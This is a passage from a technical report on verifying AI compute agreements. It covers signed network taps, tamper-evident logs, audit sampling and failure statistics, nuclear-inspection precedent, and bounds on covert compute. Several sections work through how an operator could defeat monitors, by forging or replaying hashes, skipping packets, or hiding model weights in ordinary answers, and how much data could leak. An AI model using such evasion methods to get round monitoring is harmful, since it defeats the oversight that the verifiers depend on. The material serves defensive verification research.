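If a tap signed only the hash, a prover that handled the signed hashes could present Monday's as Tuesday's, or one cable's as another's, without forging any. The signature should therefore also cover the device's identity and, as on the TNIC card, a sequence number. The number has to increase by exactly one each time, so that the verifier can detect a repeated, missing or reordered hash.

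The time is harder to include. In Cankaya's note from April 2026, the taps add timestamps, whereas in the gateway design the two parties record the arrival time themselves. With sequence numbers, the arrival time is usually enough. If hash 5,000 arrived at noon and hash 5,001 a moment later, the traffic covered by the second hash can't be from the day before. But a tap that stores its hashes and delivers them in batches needs its own clock.

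Signatures can also leak secrets. The prover can recompute every hash the tap sends, but it can't recompute a signature without the tap's private key. Many signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, so a message has many valid signatures, and a malicious tap could encode part of a secret in which one it sends. A scheme that allows only one valid signature per message prevents this. The gateway may not need signatures for every hash, because the verifier receives the hashes over a dedicated fibre and stores them itself. Signatures matter more when the prover handles the hashes or when the hashes have to serve as evidence for a third party.

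In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' training design, the verifier's signature on the last value of the chain also covers the initial commitment and the number of steps, so the trainer can't shorten the chain or present it as the record of another model.

### Who holds the key of a keyed hash

The main part of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' paper describes a tap that builds a plain SHA-256 tree. Their security analysis instead uses a keyed hash,

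h = F(K, traffic)

where K is a secret key that protects predictable traffic from dictionary attacks. The prover needs K as part of the hidden data in its proof, the tap needs it to compute the hashes, and the verifier must not learn it.

This is awkward in the stronger version of the design, where the auditor owns the tap, because the tap has to keep the key secret from its owner. A malicious tap could leak the key by sending it in place of a single hash, unless the prover checks each hash before passing it on. The analysis assumes that K stays with the prover and the tap. It leaves open what happens if somebody compromises the tap, if the prover and the tap collude, or if the parties disagree about when a key changed. Collusion would be the most damaging, because a tap under the prover's control could hash invented traffic, and the prover could then produce a valid proof about it.

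Whether a prover can exploit knowing K depends on the function F. With HMAC, a standard construction based on SHA-256, even someone who knows the key has no practical way to find two messages with the same result. Some faster keyed functions protect only against people who don't know the key, so the prover could send one message past the tap and later open another. The prover also has to commit to K before the run starts, or it could look for a different key that suits a false record.

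The parties might not need a key for training traffic. A verifier without the weights can hardly guess the activations computed from them, and the tap reveals only one root for a whole message.

### Evidence that has to last for decades

A verifier may want to reopen records from the early years of an agreement decades later. Until then, the hash commitments must stay binding and the signatures unforgeable. A large quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the most common kinds, because it could compute the private key from the public one. It would gain far less against a 256-bit hash, so SHA-256 commitments should remain binding.

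If quantum computers made it possible to forge these signatures, a verifier that had checked a signature when it arrived and kept the record safe would still know that the signature was genuine. But it could no longer convince another state, which could not tell an old signature from a new forgery. The parties can avoid this by giving copies of the roots to several states when the roots are signed, or by using signatures designed to resist quantum computers.

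Those signatures are larger. An ML-DSA signature, a type the US standards institute NIST approved in 2024, takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve scheme. Signing every 32-byte hash would multiply the verifier's storage by about 77, but signing one Merkle root per hour would add only about 21 megabytes a year.

Proof systems differ in the same way. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design uses proofs that rely on hashes and should withstand a quantum computer. The paper also mentions an optional outer layer, Groth16, which hides the inner proof inside a very short one. Groth16 is based on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer could forge its proofs and deceive the verifier. Setting it up also requires secret random numbers, and anybody who kept them could forge proofs without a quantum computer. The prover's secrets would still be safe, because a Groth16 proof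 hides its data even from someone with unlimited computing power.

Poseidon, which dates from 2019, poses a different risk because cryptographers have had much less time to attack it than SHA-256, which dates from 2001. If someone found a practical way to produce Poseidon collisions, a trainer could open its own roots to false values. The tap's SHA-256 root would still fix values that crossed a cable, but not results that stayed inside a machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that a similar hash function could replace Poseidon in their design. To protect existing records, the trainer would have to commit to the old data again with the new function before the attack became practical.

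### Electricity meters that sign their readings

Researchers in other fields proposed the same architecture earlier. An electricity supplier that charges different prices at different times of day needs frequent meter readings, which can show when a household eats, works or prays. *Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering* (Rial and Danezis, 2010) proposes that the meter sign its readings and give them only to the customer, whose own device computes the bill and proves that it is correct.

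For simple tariffs, this doesn't even take a zero-knowledge proof. Microsoft's *Privacy-friendly smart metering* (2016), a guide for meter manufacturers, gives the commitment to a reading r as

C = g^r × h^o mod p

where o is a long pseudorandom number and g, h and p are fixed public numbers. Multiplying two such commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their readings, and raising one to the power of a price multiplies its reading by that price. Suppose a customer used 2, 1 and 4 units in three periods with prices of 3, 3 and 5. The supplier computes

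C1^3 × C2^3 × C3^5 = g^29 × h^(3·o1 + 3·o2 + 5·o3)

The customer sends the bill of 29 and the combined random number 3·o1 + 3·o2 + 5·o3. If the two sides of the equation match, the bill is correct, and the supplier has learned nothing about the individual readings beyond this total.

The method works because the supplier already knows which price applies in each period. If the price depends on consumption, revealing the price would also reveal the reading. In one of Rial and Danezis's examples, the first three units cost 2 each, the next four cost 5 each and all further units cost 8 each, so nine units cost 42. The supplier signs each line of this tariff, and the customer proves in zero knowledge that the hidden reading fits a signed line and gives the stated price. According to OWASP's *Engineering privacy-friendly computations* (2014), one processor core could compute simple bills for the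 whole United Kingdom in 12 days, while proofs that involve looking up a value in a table run at 10 to 100 per second.

Rial and Danezis designed the meter's output for use in the billing proof. The commitments are already in the form the proof needs, so the customer never has to prove anything about a hash like SHA-256. The meter signs a counter along with the commitments, which lets the supplier check that the customer has reported every reading. If the supplier doesn't know how many readings to expect, the meter also has to sign the number of readings at the end of the billing period. The supplier can change its tariffs without changing the meter, just as a verifier could ask new questions about traffic that has already been recorded.

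In Microsoft's guide, the meter derives its random numbers from a 20-byte key that it shares with the customer's device, which uses the key to rebuild the commitments. Rial and Danezis warn that the supplier, which often provides the meter, could choose the seed for the meter's random numbers in advance and then open every commitment. They propose that the meter sign the readings themselves and give them to the customer, who commits to them with random numbers of its own and proves that each hidden reading carries a valid signature.

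A tap could work the same way and would then need no secret hashing key. But the verifier would no longer receive hashes directly from the tap, and would depend on the counter to detect any that the prover withheld.

### Proofs about other signed data

Checking a signature inside a proof takes a lot of computation. In *ADSNARK*, Backes, Barbosa and colleagues estimate that each signature requires more than 1,000 multiplications, and a month of electricity readings contains about 1,000 signatures. Their proof system accepts data from any trusted source, and the source doesn't need to know in advance what will be proved about the data. The source attaches a label and an authentication code to each value. Values with these codes can be added and multiplied by constants, and the result can still be authenticated. The proof system already has to compute such a sum over its inputs, so the prover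 can show that it used authentic inputs without proving each signature check separately.

In a test with 1,000 authenticated inputs, this reduced proving time from 491 to 20 seconds. But a proof that anybody can check grew from 0.3 to 126 kilobytes, and checking it took 0.61 seconds instead of 0.06. The source also has to produce codes that suit this proof system, which makes the method less flexible. A tap can also avoid the problem by signing a Merkle root. The root is public, so the verifier can check one signature outside the proof, and only the paths have to be proved.

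Signed photographs work the same way. A camera can sign each picture it takes, but the signature no longer matches once a newspaper crops or shrinks it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the newspaper can show that the published version comes from a signed original through permitted edits, without publishing the parts it cut out. The choice of hash function matters here too. An uncompressed 12-megapixel picture is 36 megabytes. At 7,500 constraints per block, hashing it with SHA-256 inside the proof would take about 4.2 billion constraints, or 70 minutes on a chip that proves a million constraints per second. A hash function like Poseidon would reduce this to about a minute, and a camera, unlike a tap, has time to compute such a hash.

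None of these proofs can correct a false measurement. A camera will sign a photograph of a screen, and a health sensor on somebody else's wrist will sign that person's pulse. Rial and Danezis assume that nobody can tamper with the meter, which rules out collusion between the meter and the customer. Even then, a customer who bypasses the meter with a cable can submit a valid proof for a bill that is too low. An electricity supplier can at least compare the readings of a whole street with the amount it delivered there, but a verifier has no equally exact total for the computations in a data centre.

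## Missing commitments and missing disclosures as signs of tampering

Cankaya argues that an operator could not keep its traffic out of the record just by disabling the tap, because the verifier would notice that hashes from the tap, or results from the auditing environment, had stopped arriving. The operator would also have to make the tap send plausible hashes that hold up in later proofs. If a third party has its own monitor on the same cable, the operator has to defeat both monitors at the same time.

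### The silence-or-forge argument

The argument has five steps:

1. The verifier knows when the monitor's next message is due, so it notices if the message doesn't come.
2. The operator wants its cheating to stay hidden, so it can't accept a visible gap.
3. It therefore needs a stream of false hashes for as long as the hidden work lasts.
4. The verifier will later challenge some of the hashes, and the operator can't predict which.
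5. For each challenged hash, the operator must produce data that match it and pass a replay or a zero-knowledge proof.

If all this holds, the operator gains little by breaking into the monitor unless it can also fabricate a record that shows compliance. The argument covers only attacks on the monitor itself, because a cable that bypasses the tap leaves no gap in the record and requires no false hashes.

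The difficulty of the forgery depends on how much control the attacker has. The weakest attacker can only switch the monitor off. If the monitor is a passive tap, traffic keeps flowing after it is switched off. The 200,000-chip data centre sends out about 600 gigabits a second, enough to send the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1's weights in 11 seconds, so the verifier can't dismiss even a one-minute gap as a glitch. The gateway sits in the path of the traffic, so the parties could build it to stop forwarding packets whenever the hashes stop. The operator would then lose income during an outage, but no traffic would pass through unrecorded.

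An attacker who can make the monitor send arbitrary values could fill the gap with random 32-byte strings. These look exactly like hashes, so the verifier notices nothing at first. But nobody can find data that hash to a random string, so the operator fails every challenge that falls on one. If the false hashes cover one hour in a 30-day month, 3,000 random challenges have a 98.5% chance of hitting at least one.

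The operator could then blame the monitor, which belongs to the verifier. This excuse is weak because the operator receives a copy of every hash and is supposed to recompute it immediately. An agreement could give the operator ten minutes, for example, to object to a wrong hash. After that, any hash the operator can't open would count against it.

Hashes copied from earlier honest work would open correctly. But if the monitor signs each hash together with a sequence number, a copied hash has the wrong number, and the attacker can't correct it without the signing key. The verifier can also search its own store for repeated hashes, since two groups of packets should practically never be identical as long as each message contains a timestamp and an identifier.

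An attacker who fully controls the monitor, including its signing key, can hash traffic that never crossed the cable. The verifier then receives correctly numbered and signed hashes of invented records, and the operator can produce valid zero-knowledge proofs about them as long as an approved model gives the recorded answers.

### What a forger still has to compute

Even with full control, the forger must commit to every invented record before it knows which ones the verifier will sample. Each record therefore needs an answer that an approved model actually gives. If the records show all 200,000 chips busy with approved work, and the forger computes every answer afresh, it needs all 200,000 chips to do so and has none left for hidden work.

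The forger can reduce this work by falsely reporting a day of low usage, since a record in which half the chips are idle takes half as much honest computation, or by attributing the traffic to the smallest model on the approved list. In both cases, a verifier who adds up the declared work will ask why the operator is leaving expensive chips unused.

Reusing answers takes even less computation. The forger takes a stored request and answer, changes the timestamp, and hashes the record again. The hash is new, but a replay still gives the recorded answer, so the record passes. The only sign of forgery is that the same request may appear twice among the challenged records. With a stock of one million answers, a sample of 3,000 records contains 4.5 repeated pairs on average, so the auditing environment has a 99% chance of seeing at least one. With a stock of one billion, the average falls to 0.0045.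 The data centre could generate a billion answers of 1,000 tokens each in about 42 minutes. To expose this forgery, the parties would have to search all the requests for repetitions, not just the sampled ones.

Training records are harder to reuse, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. A forger has to carry out the declared run somewhere or construct a false transcript that a rerun would not expose.

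An invented record must also agree with what outsiders have seen. The verifier could open ordinary customer accounts, send test requests, and later look for the hashes of those requests in the record. If the monitor had been hashing invented traffic at the time, those hashes would be missing.

The forger can avoid most of these difficulties by making the monitor hash all the permitted traffic correctly and skip the forbidden packets. The monitor then neither goes silent nor reports false hashes, so Cankaya's argument does not cover this case. The best defence is a second device on the same cable, from a different supplier, that the operator has not compromised. The argument therefore depends on Cankaya's other proposal when an attacker fully controls a monitor. That proposal is to build each tap from several simple devices and compare their output.

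### When a missing message counts

A missing message is evidence of tampering only if one was due. If a tap sends one hash for every 100 packets, a minute without hashes may mean only that fewer than 100 packets crossed the cable in that time.

Sequence numbers reveal a hash missing from the middle of a series, but not one missing from the end. If the last hash to arrive was number 5,000, the verifier can't tell whether there was another one after it. The tap could fix this by sending a signed message every second, even when the cable is idle, with the number of its latest hash. At about 100 bytes each, these messages would add roughly 3 gigabytes a year. Their content has to be completely predictable, or a malicious tap could hide secrets in it.

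Cankaya also considers having the taps sign the root of a Merkle mountain range, a row of Merkle trees that grows as new hashes arrive. Each signed root then covers all earlier hashes. If the prover's equipment drops some hashes on the way to the verifier, the next root to arrive won't match the root of the verifier's copy.

Openings and audit results need deadlines because the verifier requests them at irregular times. Without a deadline, an operator could withhold an incriminating record for years by claiming to be still retrieving it.

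The monitor itself generates the sequence numbers and regular messages, so they don't reveal packets that it skips. To detect these, the verifier needs an independent count. At the uplink, for example, a simple second device could count packets even if it were too slow to hash them.

### Logs on machines that an attacker may capture

Computer security has an older version of this problem, in which an intruder who takes over a computer wants to erase the traces from its log. In the 1990s, the cryptographers Bellare and Yee defined a goal called forward integrity, which means that the intruder can't alter entries made before the takeover without detection.

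Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describe a log with this property. The machine and a trusted server start with a shared secret key A0. For entry j, the machine computes

tag_j = MAC(A_j, Y_j)

A_(j+1) = H(A_j)

where MAC is a keyed hash and Y_j is the value of a hash chain over all entries so far. The machine erases each key as soon as it has computed the next one. The server knows A0, so it can compute every key and check every tag. An intruder who arrives after entry 10 finds only A11. Since nobody can run a hash function backwards, the intruder can't compute A7 and forge a new tag for entry 7.

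The intruder can still delete entries 8 to 10. The remaining log ends at entry 7 and all its tags are correct, so it looks like the log of a machine that stopped working then. *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data*, a thesis on such schemes, calls this log truncation. The intruder can't add a new entry 8, because that would need the erased key A8. But they can leave the shortened log as it is and keep the machine from producing more entries.

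In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, a machine that finishes normally therefore writes a closing entry before it erases its last key. If the server's reply to the opening message doesn't arrive by a fixed time, the machine records an abnormal closure. Without that entry, an intruder could delete the entire log and claim that the reply never came. Some later schemes keep one combined tag for the whole log and overwrite it whenever they add an entry. To hide the removal of the last entries, an intruder would need an older version of the tag, which no longer exists unless somebody kept a copy.

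Schneier and Kelsey also state that cryptography can't prevent entries from being deleted, and that it reveals a deletion only if the machine eventually contacts the server. Cryptography can't protect entries written after an intruder captures the machine either, since the intruder then controls what the machine writes. A machine with a constant, fast and reliable connection to the server could send each entry immediately and wouldn't need the scheme.

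If a tap sends hashes to the verifier over its own fibre, an operator that captures the tap at noon can't change the hashes that the verifier received at 11:59, but can falsify everything after noon. The verifier may not know when the capture happened, so if inspectors find that somebody has tampered with the tap, the verifier has to distrust its hashes back to the last inspection that found it intact. With monthly inspections, the verifier could lose a month of evidence.

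Forward integrity assumes that the machine is honest until somebody captures it. This assumption suits the verifier's tap but not the records that the prover writes, such as the manifest or the trainer's chain, because the prover may be dishonest from the start. Crosby and Wallach (2009) study this harder case in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. Their logger signs a new commitment after every entry, and auditors can demand a consistency proof between any two commitments.

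Suppose the log has 100 entries and the logger replaces the last ten. An auditor who holds the hundredth commitment will detect this, because the logger can't prove that the new log contains the old one, but an auditor who holds only the ninetieth will accept the new version. Crosby and Wallach therefore require clients to pass each commitment to the auditors immediately, and at least one auditor to check it. If the logger knows that nobody will check a commitment, it can rewrite the entries that only this commitment covers without being detected.

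Such checks need little data. For a log of 80 million events, one prototype proves that a randomly chosen event is present with 3 kilobytes of data, whereas a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. A trainer could therefore send the verifier a commitment every few seconds, and could then rewrite only the last few seconds of its record undetected.

### Why the verifier must not draw again

In the version of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' audit that divides training into windows, the prover fails if it can't open a drawn record, if its replay from a checkpoint doesn't reproduce the record, if its proof arrives late, or if it breaks off the audit after the draw. The verifier never responds by drawing again or leaving the missing record out of the sample.

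A new draw would let the operator discard samples that contain false records. If 0.1% of the records are false and the verifier opens 1,000, the sample has a 63% chance of containing at least one false record. If the operator may break off one audit and ask for a new draw, it gets caught only if both samples contain a false record, which happens 40% of the time. With five draws, the probability falls to 10%. If the verifier instead replaced individual missing records, the operator could withhold every false one, and the probability of catching it would fall to zero.

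The list of rejections also includes the verifier's failure to open the random seed. An agreement would have to count this against the verifier, because otherwise the verifier could make an honest prover fail by doing nothing. If the randomness comes from a public beacon, nobody has to open a seed.

Missing results from the auditing environment should be treated just as strictly. A result leaves the facility only if the parties' computers agree, so an operator could program its own cluster to disagree whenever a record is bad. The verifier would then receive no result instead of a bad one. Suppose that the parties tolerate ten missing results in 3,000 audits. An operator that falsifies 0.1% of its records would have three bad results to suppress on average. It would be detected only if it had more than ten, so the tolerance reduces the probability of detection from 95% to 0.03%.

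The verifier can abuse the same allowance. Cankaya counts one leaked bit for each deliberate fault, but a verifier's cluster that stores a secret from one audit to the next can leak more. The choice of which ten out of 3,000 audits fail can encode about 94 bits, most of an ordinary encryption key. Wiping the clusters' memory after each audit would limit this leakage. The parties should also keep the allowance as small as the hardware permits and investigate every missing result, including those within the allowance.

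The strict rule makes the operator responsible for its own disks. If one record in 10,000 becomes unreadable, 1,000 checks a day will produce about 36 failures a year. With two copies that fail independently, the loss rate falls to one in 100 million, or about one expected failure every 270 years. By the earlier estimate, the operator can afford a second set of disks, so the verifier need not accept most storage faults as an excuse.

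### Faults in the computation itself

A second copy doesn't help if the chip made a mistake. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 chips would have 96 hardware failures a day. They base this on Meta's training of Llama 3, which had 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips. That is about one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, and 200,000 chips run for 4.8 million chip-hours a day. The researchers found no comparable figures for inference, so the estimate is rough.

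These failures are visible because a server stops or an answer breaks off. Cankaya and colleagues propose searching the hashed traffic for suspicious failure rates. If failures occur independently, there will usually be between about 76 and 116 a day, so an operator could hide a few fake ones in a single day. But over 30 days, honest hardware would have about 2,880 failures, give or take 110, so even six extra a day would be noticeable.

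Silent errors, in which a chip computes a wrong number without any warning, are harder to deal with. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the rate at one error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, or 100 to 1,000 errors in a training run of ten million chip-hours. If the run has 100,000 steps and each error affects a different step, 0.1% to 1% of the steps are wrong. The prover can't reproduce such a step, because a rerun gives the correct numbers and the hashes were computed from the wrong ones.

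An honest trainer therefore has about as many bad steps as the cheaters in the earlier sampling examples. A verifier that thoroughly checked 1,000 full steps of an honest run would have a 63% to more than 99.99% chance of finding at least one error. If an agreement treated every rejected step as a violation, most honest trainers would be found in violation. The mixture of mostly small checks, which takes less computation, would find fewer of these errors but also fewer of a cheater's changes.

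Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing natural errors from deliberate changes as an open problem. Natural errors should be random, independent of earlier ones, and correlated with known causes such as heat or a faulty row of memory. A statistical test might use these patterns to tell the two apart, but somebody would first have to measure how errors are distributed on current chips. A skilled adversary could then try to imitate the natural pattern.

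In some cases, an operator can prove that a fault was innocent. Suppose one bit flips on the operator's disk, in a 20-kilobyte group of packets that the tap has already hashed, so the stored data no longer match the hash. The auditing environment can flip each of the 160,000 bits in turn and hash the result, which takes a few seconds. One version will match, which shows that the stored copy differs from the original in a single bit. A forbidden record has practically no chance of passing this test. The method doesn't work for errors in the computation, because the hash then commits the operator to the wrong result. For those errors, the parties could repeat the work on the suspect chip, since a defective chip may make the same mistake again.

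### How much one failure proves

Suppose that a verifier makes 1,000 checks a day and that innocent faults spoil one check in 10,000. A cheating operator would falsify 0.1% of its records, and before looking at the results, the verifier thinks there is a 1% chance that the operator is cheating. These numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration. The probability of at least one failure in a day is

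honest operator: 1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%

cheating operator: 1 − 0.9989^1000 ≈ 66.7%

If the verifier learns only that the day had a failure, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of cheating as

(0.01 × 0.667) / (0.01 × 0.667 + 0.99 × 0.095) ≈ 6.6%

A failure therefore makes cheating about seven times more likely than before, but the operator is still probably honest. An honest operator would have such a day about 35 times a year. The number of failures says more:

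| Failures in one day | Probability if honest | Probability if cheating | Chance that the operator is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 33.3% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 36.6% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 0.45% | 20.1% | 31% |
| 3 | 0.015% | 7.4% | 83% |

The verifier can get stronger evidence without accusing anyone by opening more records from the same day. The new checks must be added to the first sample, so that its failure still counts. In 10,000 more checks, an honest operator would have about one further failure and a cheating operator about 11. The chance of cheating rises from 6.6% to 95% if at least five of the new checks fail, and drops to about 0.1% if four or fewer fail.

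The verifier can also count failures over a longer period. In 30 days, the honest operator would have about three failures and the cheater 33. An alarm set at 12 failures would go off falsely for an honest operator in about one month out of 14,000 and would almost never miss this cheater. But a more cautious cheater that falsified only one record in 10,000 would average six failures a month and have a 2% chance of setting off the alarm. In the 200,000-chip data centre, falsifying records at that rate would mean about 3.5 million false answers a day. Over a year, this cheater would average 73 failures and an honest operator 36.5, so the verifier could tell them apart, but only after months of hidden work.

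These calculations assume that faults are independent and that the parties know how often they occur, but one software bug could spoil hundreds of checks on the same day. An operator planning to cheat could also cause faults while the parties are measuring the normal rate, so that later failures look ordinary.

### From a failed check to a finding

Cankaya considers the choice of what to disclose at each step after a failed check partly a political question. Cankaya mentions the overconfident intelligence assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against treating ambiguous technical signs as proof.

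The extra checks would be a sensible first stage, because they happen in the auditing environment and reveal almost nothing new. If they pointed to cheating, the verifier could ask to open all the records around each failure, and then to examine the chips, disks and taps involved. Each further stage exposes more of an honest operator's secrets, so the operator needs some assurance that the verifier won't fake failures to justify it. It helps that each party keeps copies of the hashes, because if the tap sent a wrong hash, the operator can show that it objected at the time.

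A third state that wanted the agreement to collapse could also sabotage a monitor and leave the two parties to blame each other.

### Cameras and seals in nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long experience with monitoring equipment that fails. Its inspectors measure a stock of nuclear material, seal the store and often install a camera. As long as the seal and the recordings are intact, they don't have to measure everything again at the next visit. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors look for the cause and measure the stock again. This takes time, but the failure need not lead to an accusation.

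This remedy was not available in Iran. On 23 June 2021, saboteurs attacked a workshop in Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The attack destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras there and badly damaged another, and Iran removed all four. When inspectors examined the cameras in September, the destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing. Iran did not agree to let the agency install new cameras until December. In June 2022, Iran removed 27 IAEA cameras from its nuclear sites. The agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges and could not restore it.

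The sabotage explained why the camera had stopped recording, but not why its storage medium was missing. The IAEA reported that it no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had, but it did not conclude from the gap that Iran had secretly made more. Under the agency's standard safeguards agreement, its Board of Governors may report a state to the UN Security Council without proof that nuclear material was diverted to weapons, if the Board finds that the agency can't verify that none was. An agreement on AI could likewise attach a consequence to lost evidence, such as a pause in operation until the monitors work again, and leave it to the investigation to determine guilt.

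The IAEA also has other evidence. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that its safeguards combine accounts of nuclear material with inspections and environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared work. Inspectors can still weigh uranium after a camera fails, but they may not know where to find centrifuge parts made in an unmonitored workshop. Computation is more like the centrifuge parts. If a tap fails for an hour, the operator can show the verifier its own records of that hour, but no later measurement can establish what the chips were doing.

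## Undeclared work and hidden output channels

An operator could prove that every answer it sold came from an approved model and still train a forbidden model on otherwise idle chips. The operator can show that a job ran by opening one record, but to show that nothing else ran, it has to account for everything the machines could have done. Harack and colleagues list this asymmetric burden of proof among the challenges of verifying AI agreements.

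The weaker claim that chips do little besides an allowed computation is easier to test, and *notes on software based compute usage verification* examines whether the chips' owners can prove it. "Little" can be defined as a number. Evidence of declared work gives only a lower limit on what the chips did, but this claim needs an upper limit. To find one, the verifier can look for a resource that hidden work needs and whose total the verifier knows. The candidates are the traffic leaving the building, the chips' computing time and energy, and their memory.

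### Hidden data in ordinary answers

Hidden work is useful elsewhere only if its results leave the building. Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway to block those results, not to prevent the work itself. But the gateway must let customers' answers through, and an operator could use steganography to hide data in those answers while making them look innocent.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies hidden output channels as a means of theft, in which an attacker who has taken over a company's server smuggles out the model's weights in replies to customers. Under an AI agreement, the attacker would be the operator itself, but the calculation of how much hidden data the replies can carry is the same.

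In this design, a separate, isolated server reruns a random sample of the answers with the same random seed. For each token, it estimates how likely an honest server would have been to pick that token, allowing for ordinary rounding differences. One of the two estimators is Token-DiFR, the method described earlier for replay. At most positions only one token is plausible, so the attacker has few opportunities to choose between tokens.

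The researchers tested four open models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion weights, the check left the attacker less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. This slows a theft by a factor of more than 200. If a company sends out one terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The 0.5% figure is an upper limit for any method of hiding data, and a real attack would probably be slower.

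An attacker can't avoid detection by filling a small share of the answers with stolen weights. A token from Llama 3.1's vocabulary can carry at most about 17 bits, so an answer of 1,000 tokens holds about 17,000. The model's 810 gigabytes of weights would fill about 380 million answers. If the verifier checks 3,000 of the data centre's 35 billion answers each day, its samples will include about 33 of the answers that carry weights, whether the attacker sends them in one day or over a year. The attacker therefore has to hide the data within the differences that the check tolerates.

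### From 0.1 bits per token to a whole model

Cankaya and colleagues apply this result to a data centre with 200,000 chips. They take 0.5% of 17 bits, which is roughly 0.1 bits per token, and multiply it by the rate at which the data centre produces tokens:

0.1 × 4 × 10^8 tokens per second = 4 × 10^7 bits per second = 40 Mbit/s

That is 5 megabytes a second, enough to send out one terabyte in 2.3 days. Without the check, sending it would take about 20 minutes. Rinberg and colleagues found about the same slowdown, but this data centre sends out some 70 times as much data as the company in their example. The estimate is a worst case because it assumes that every chip is busy serving customers and that the attacker controls every answer.

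The other channels through the gateway are much smaller, provided its designers deal with timing. The number and order of packets could carry a lot of data, so Cankaya and colleagues propose fixing both for each connection. The operator could then signal only by opening and closing connections, or by passing off deliberate interruptions as hardware failures. If there are 96 failures a day and the point where each answer breaks off carries about 13 bits, the interruptions could leak roughly 1,200 bits a day. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 18 million years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take five hours.

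Exact replay would remove most of the large channel. The 0.1 bits exist because the check tolerates rounding differences. If every rerun is exact, each request has only one correct answer, and the hidden capacity falls towards zero. The parties would also have to fix how the random seeds are chosen, since an operator free to choose the seeds could choose among answers.

The match would have to be almost perfect. For one terabyte to take ten years to leave this data centre, the hidden capacity must be below about 0.00006 bits per token, roughly 1,600 times less than 0.1. One freely chosen token in every 270,000 would be enough to reach that limit.

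Cankaya and colleagues also suggest a remedy for services that can't repeat their work exactly. The chips would send the gateway the scores of about 50 likely tokens. The gateway would add just enough noise to mask the rounding differences, pick a token and send its choice back. They estimate that this would take microseconds per token, compared with about 30 milliseconds for computing the scores. Nobody has yet shown that the noise wouldn't make the answers worse.

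### Bounding what a permitted computation can't explain

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 proposal, makes such a limit the purpose of the whole audit. All traffic from the prover's machines passes through a device called an interlock, which records commitments to the encrypted data. The verifier picks outputs at random, and the prover has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts them well, but not that its chips ran that computation.

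Information theory provides a way to measure how good a prediction is. If the permitted computation gives the recorded token a probability P, that token contains

−log2 P

bits that the computation doesn't explain. A token with a predicted probability of 99% contains 0.014 unexplained bits, one with 50% contains 1 bit, and one picked blindly from a vocabulary of 150,000 contains about 17. Suppose the computation gives the expected token 98% and each of two near-ties 1%, and that the recorded tokens follow these odds. The average is then

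0.98 × 0.029 + 0.02 × 6.64 ≈ 0.16 bits per token

which is close to the figure that Cankaya and colleagues use.

Under this approach, a rounding difference only uses up part of an agreed allowance, so nobody has to investigate it as a failed check. Resending a stored answer, which undermined the claim that a matching hash proves fresh computation, is also harmless here. A stored answer is as predictable from the request as a new one, so it carries no information from hidden work.

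The proposal describes three ways to do the recomputation without exposing secrets. The prover can recompute inside an enclosure the verifier controls, the verifier can recompute inside one the prover controls, or the prover can supply a zero-knowledge proof. The design is still a sketch, with a prototype planned.

A limit on outgoing information makes it hard to send out a large result, such as a trained model. It can't rule out a hidden computation whose result is only a few lines of text, or one that the operator uses inside the building. In those cases, the verifier has to estimate how much hidden work the machines could have done.

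### Comparing declared work with the chips' capacity

Scher and Thiergart describe a method they call compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms that the register is correct, and the operator then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

The unexplained share of capacity has to be small. If an Nvidia H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a typical rate for training, about 800 of them would take a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The register of a data centre with 200,000 chips would have to account for 99.6% of its capacity to rule out such a run. If 5% were unexplained, those 10,000 chips could reach the threshold in about a month.

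*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets a looser target of 95%. Its author assumes that a state might have about 5% of its chips at secret sites anyway, and would gain little from hiding a similar share at monitored ones. The verifier would rerun a sample of the declared requests, measure the chip time or memory they take, scale this up to all declared requests, and compare the total with the servers' capacity.

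That comparison needs a realistic figure for capacity. Nvidia lists the A100's peak speed as 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured only 247 trillion. Against the published peak, a fully occupied chip would seem to have a fifth of its capacity free. The verifier therefore has to know how fast the declared work runs in practice. If the operator's software is faster than the operator admits, the operator gains spare time that the register doesn't show.

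As a separate check, the verifier can put its own meter on the electricity supply, because every operation uses energy. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work a perfect meter could miss, assuming that some other method has already confirmed the declared work. Their bound is set by either the energy left unexplained by uncertainty about the declared work or the time the declared work leaves free, whichever allows less hidden work.

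On an A100, a declared 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. A hidden 8-bit operation could use as little as 0.51, and the chip's published peak for these is twice as high. Uncertainty about the power the chip draws when idle adds another 0.26 to the energy limit. If the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, the limits are

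energy: 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

time: (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

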